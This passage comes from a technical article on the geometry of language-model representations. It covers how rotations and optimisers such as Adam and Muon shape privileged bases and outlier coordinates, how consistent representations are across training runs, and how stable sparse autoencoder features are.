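The softmax guarantees part of this last result. In any model with this softmax, adding $a\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly $a\,\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{\text{queen}}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{king}})$. The empirical finding is that the change barely affected other concepts, such as capitalisation, which again depends on the concepts being perpendicular.

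But near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Yao and colleagues cite a related argument that whitening itself can produce the pattern.

LLaMA-2's architecture also removes most of the freedom that makes it necessary to choose an inner product. Just before the output step, the model divides its vector by the root mean square of the coordinates, an operation called RMSNorm, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which we can merge into the output vectors. If two such models have the same probabilities, their normalised vectors differ by a single invertible map that preserves the length of each one. Given enough varied contexts, that map must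 be a rotation. The probabilities therefore determine the ordinary angles between the normalised vectors, though these angles may not be the best guide to meaning.

Training may also help. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent tends to make the directions for independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Similarly, word2vec's solutions are nearly balanced because of the training algorithm, since the likelihood doesn't determine that part of the geometry.

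### Neurons, attention and the residual stream

Most interpretability research studies earlier layers, where different parts of the network allow different changes of coordinates. A transformer passes information between layers through the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its result. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

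The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number, or neuron. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, and the next matrix can't undo it. This makes the neurons a privileged basis. Without changing what the network computes, we can only reorder them or, with ReLU, multiply a neuron by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

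Neuron 17 is thus a real part of the computation, but it may not stand for a single concept. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that language models pack many concepts into the same weights, so one neuron often responds to several.

Each attention head in a large language model has the same kind of symmetry as skip-gram. The head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product determines how much the first token draws on the second. Applying an invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys leaves every dot product unchanged. Yao and colleagues use this to challenge the explanation behind KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with one another. Because these maps can change the cosines, two settings of the weights that compute exactly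 the same function could make KeyDiff discard different tokens. Rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent word order, restricts these maps but still allows some that distort angles.

| Vectors | Known changes that keep the predictions | Do cosines survive? | Do single coordinates survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, with the softmax as the only constraint | any invertible map | no | no |
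| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations | yes | no |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | any invertible map | no | no |
| ReLU neurons | reordering and positive rescaling | no | yes, apart from order and scale |

Cain's experiments with image classifiers indicate how much cosines can change when any invertible map is possible. Cain also applied a series of increasingly strong maps to the network for colour photographs. With a map whose strongest stretch was 20 times its weakest, cosines changed by 0.08 on average and about 37 per cent of images got a new nearest neighbour, but every prediction stayed the same. Cain tested no transformers and notes that residual connections and normalisation may restrict which maps are possible. Stretching the residual stream would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by, and so change the predictions.

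### Outlier coordinates and Adam

Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times as large as any other, although the architecture gives no reason for any coordinate of the residual stream to be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. These would be unlikely if the model stored each feature along a random direction, because a feature would then contribute only about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3 per cent, of its size to a typical coordinate.

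As a more general test, they calculated the kurtosis of the coordinates of each token's vector. Without special axes, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, with an excess kurtosis of zero. The trained model's vectors had a far higher excess kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly zero when they rotated the same vectors at random. Şenel and colleagues' study of GloVe lacked this comparison with random rotations.

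The team then tested three suspects:

| Suspect | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which treats coordinates slightly differently | Train with a version that any rotation leaves unchanged | Outliers remained |
| Rounding errors when the model runs | Rotate the whole trained model | Loss changed far less than between random seeds |
| Rounding errors during training | Put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers | Training worked equally well |

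The last experiment also helped locate the outliers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but appeared in the rotated coordinates the layers used for calculation. When every connection had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. The model evidently doesn't need special axes, but its layers create them together if they share coordinates.

That left Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero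 without it. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so repeating the comparison on a large model would take a lot of compute. One small model can't establish that Adam causes every outlier in larger ones, but the contrast is hard to explain any other way.

Because Adam depends on the axes, a rotation that doesn't change what the starting model computes can change what the trained model computes, which doesn't happen in word2vec. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each head. Under gradient descent, or a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights, each pair kept computing the same function apart from rounding error. Under ordinary Adam, they diverged at the first step. By the end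 of training, the matrices that determine the dot products between queries and keys differed by 56 per cent of their size.

Rotating the coordinates rotates Muon's updates in the same way, so Muon should produce fewer outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation of all the optimisers tested. But a higher learning rate raised the ratio for every optimiser, including Muon, so treating coordinates separately can't be the only cause of outliers.

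Outliers also make it harder to store a model's numbers in 4 bits each. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained with Muon on a trillion tokens, that withstood this compression much better than one trained with Adam. The Muon model's designers had also changed the normalisation and the embedding layer, so we can't tell how much Muon contributed. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), which used Muon only for fine-tuning, activation kurtosis was lower than with Adam on four benchmarks but not on all of them.

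Developers now use Muon to pretrain large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among these models, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2. The latter also notes that developers typically keep Adam for the embeddings. Since the embeddings feed directly into the residual stream, these models could still have some special axes. As with AdaGrad, such an axis needn't have a meaning or keep the same coordinate number in the next run.

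### How closely do separate runs agree?

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two common meanings of a "reliable" representation. A representation is consistent if every training run finds the same one up to a simple transformation, and correct if it matches the factors that produced the data. Training runs can consistently find a representation that doesn't match those factors.

On consistency between runs, they extend Roeder and colleagues' result to earlier layers, with an added error term. If two runs compute the same outputs, and the layers after the one being studied stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the hidden states of the two runs match up to a rotation and a shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. This expression is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 1.1 for L = 0.5, so the guarantee weakens quickly. L is also hard to measure in a real network.

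They then compared pairs of models trained separately on the same data. Pythia is a family of small language models available from several training runs, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. The table gives the average distance between the two models' vectors for the same input after each kind of alignment, as a share of the space's diameter.

| Pair | Reordering only | Rotation | Any linear map | ICA |
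|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

For Pythia, a rotation does nearly as well as a general linear map, as we would expect if normalisation leaves mostly rotations. The best linear map still leaves 60 per cent of the error that remains after reordering alone, so Nelson and colleagues seem generous in calling the linear alignment of such models excellent. ICA, which needs no matched inputs, achieves only a quarter of the improvement that the best rotation does. On masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of their input, it achieves nearly 60 per cent.

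Testing correctness requires data whose factors are known. On computer-generated and robot-arm images that meet this requirement, ICA raised an autoencoder's score for keeping one factor per coordinate from 0.39 to 0.65, slightly above the scores of several models designed for that purpose.

In a test on microscope images of cells, the choice of axes affected how well a classifier that used one coordinate at a time could detect whether an experiment had altered a particular gene. For the gene MTOR, the probability that it ranked an altered sample above an unaltered one was 0.690 after whitening, 0.679 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. ICA also gave better results than the random rotation for the other five genes. All the versions contain the same information, so the differences come from the axes. Ordinary text has no comparable list of true factors,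 so for language models we can mostly test only consistency.

### Sparse autoencoders

Since coordinates of the residual stream are hard to interpret, many researchers look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to hidden states. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. If we rotate the hidden states, we can rotate the encoder and decoder to match without changing the feature strengths or the training error. Yao and colleagues note that a general map A changes the error, because the error is a squared distance.

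As with Faruqui and colleagues' sparse codes, different random starts can lead to different features, even when the autoencoders are trained on the same language model. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that features from TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K strongest features for each token, depend heavily on the random seed. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, the older method of penalising the sum of the feature strengths gave consistent features but a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They propose a third method, which adjusts each feature's threshold during training to control how often it is active, and report that it gives both consistent features and a good trade-off on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also prove that a simplified version recovers the true features if the hidden states really are sparse mixtures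 of fixed directions. The proof doesn't show that a language model's hidden states fit that description, and an autoencoder could be consistent because its training rule always makes the same choice, rather than because it has found the true features. Groups of features may also be more consistent than single ones. Chen and colleagues mention work by Papadimitriou and others that found groups to be remarkably stable across runs.

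Separate training runs of the language model itself also produce different orientations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained sparse autoencoders on separate runs of Pythia-70M, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream. An autoencoder from one run reconstructed another run's hidden states worse than guessing their average would. After a Procrustes rotation fitted on one batch of text, its score was within 0.025 of its score on its own model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the strongest patterns agree up to a rotation. The evidence is weaker for weak features, since a few strong directions can account for most of the variance.

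McCann also concludes that the rotations between runs are uniformly random, which the reported measures don't show. One is the size of R − I, where R is the fitted rotation. It came within 0.1 per cent of the expected value, 32, but because

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2=2d-2\operatorname{tr}R,$$

this means only that the diagonal of R adds up to nearly zero. The same is true if R merely reorders the coordinates and flips signs at random. Such a matrix also has eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the unit circle, as McCann found for R. The two runs could therefore have the same special axes in a different order, as we might expect after training with Adam.

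Another of McCann's results is harder to explain. Before any alignment, 98 per cent of the features in one autoencoder had a counterpart in the other with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine of the best matches was over 0.9. If a random rotation separated the two sets of features, the best match among several thousand candidates should have a cosine of only about 0.2. Perhaps the two autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions hardly moved during training. Researchers who rely on matching directions could therefore conclude that two models share nearly all their features, even though an autoencoder trained on one fails completely on the other.
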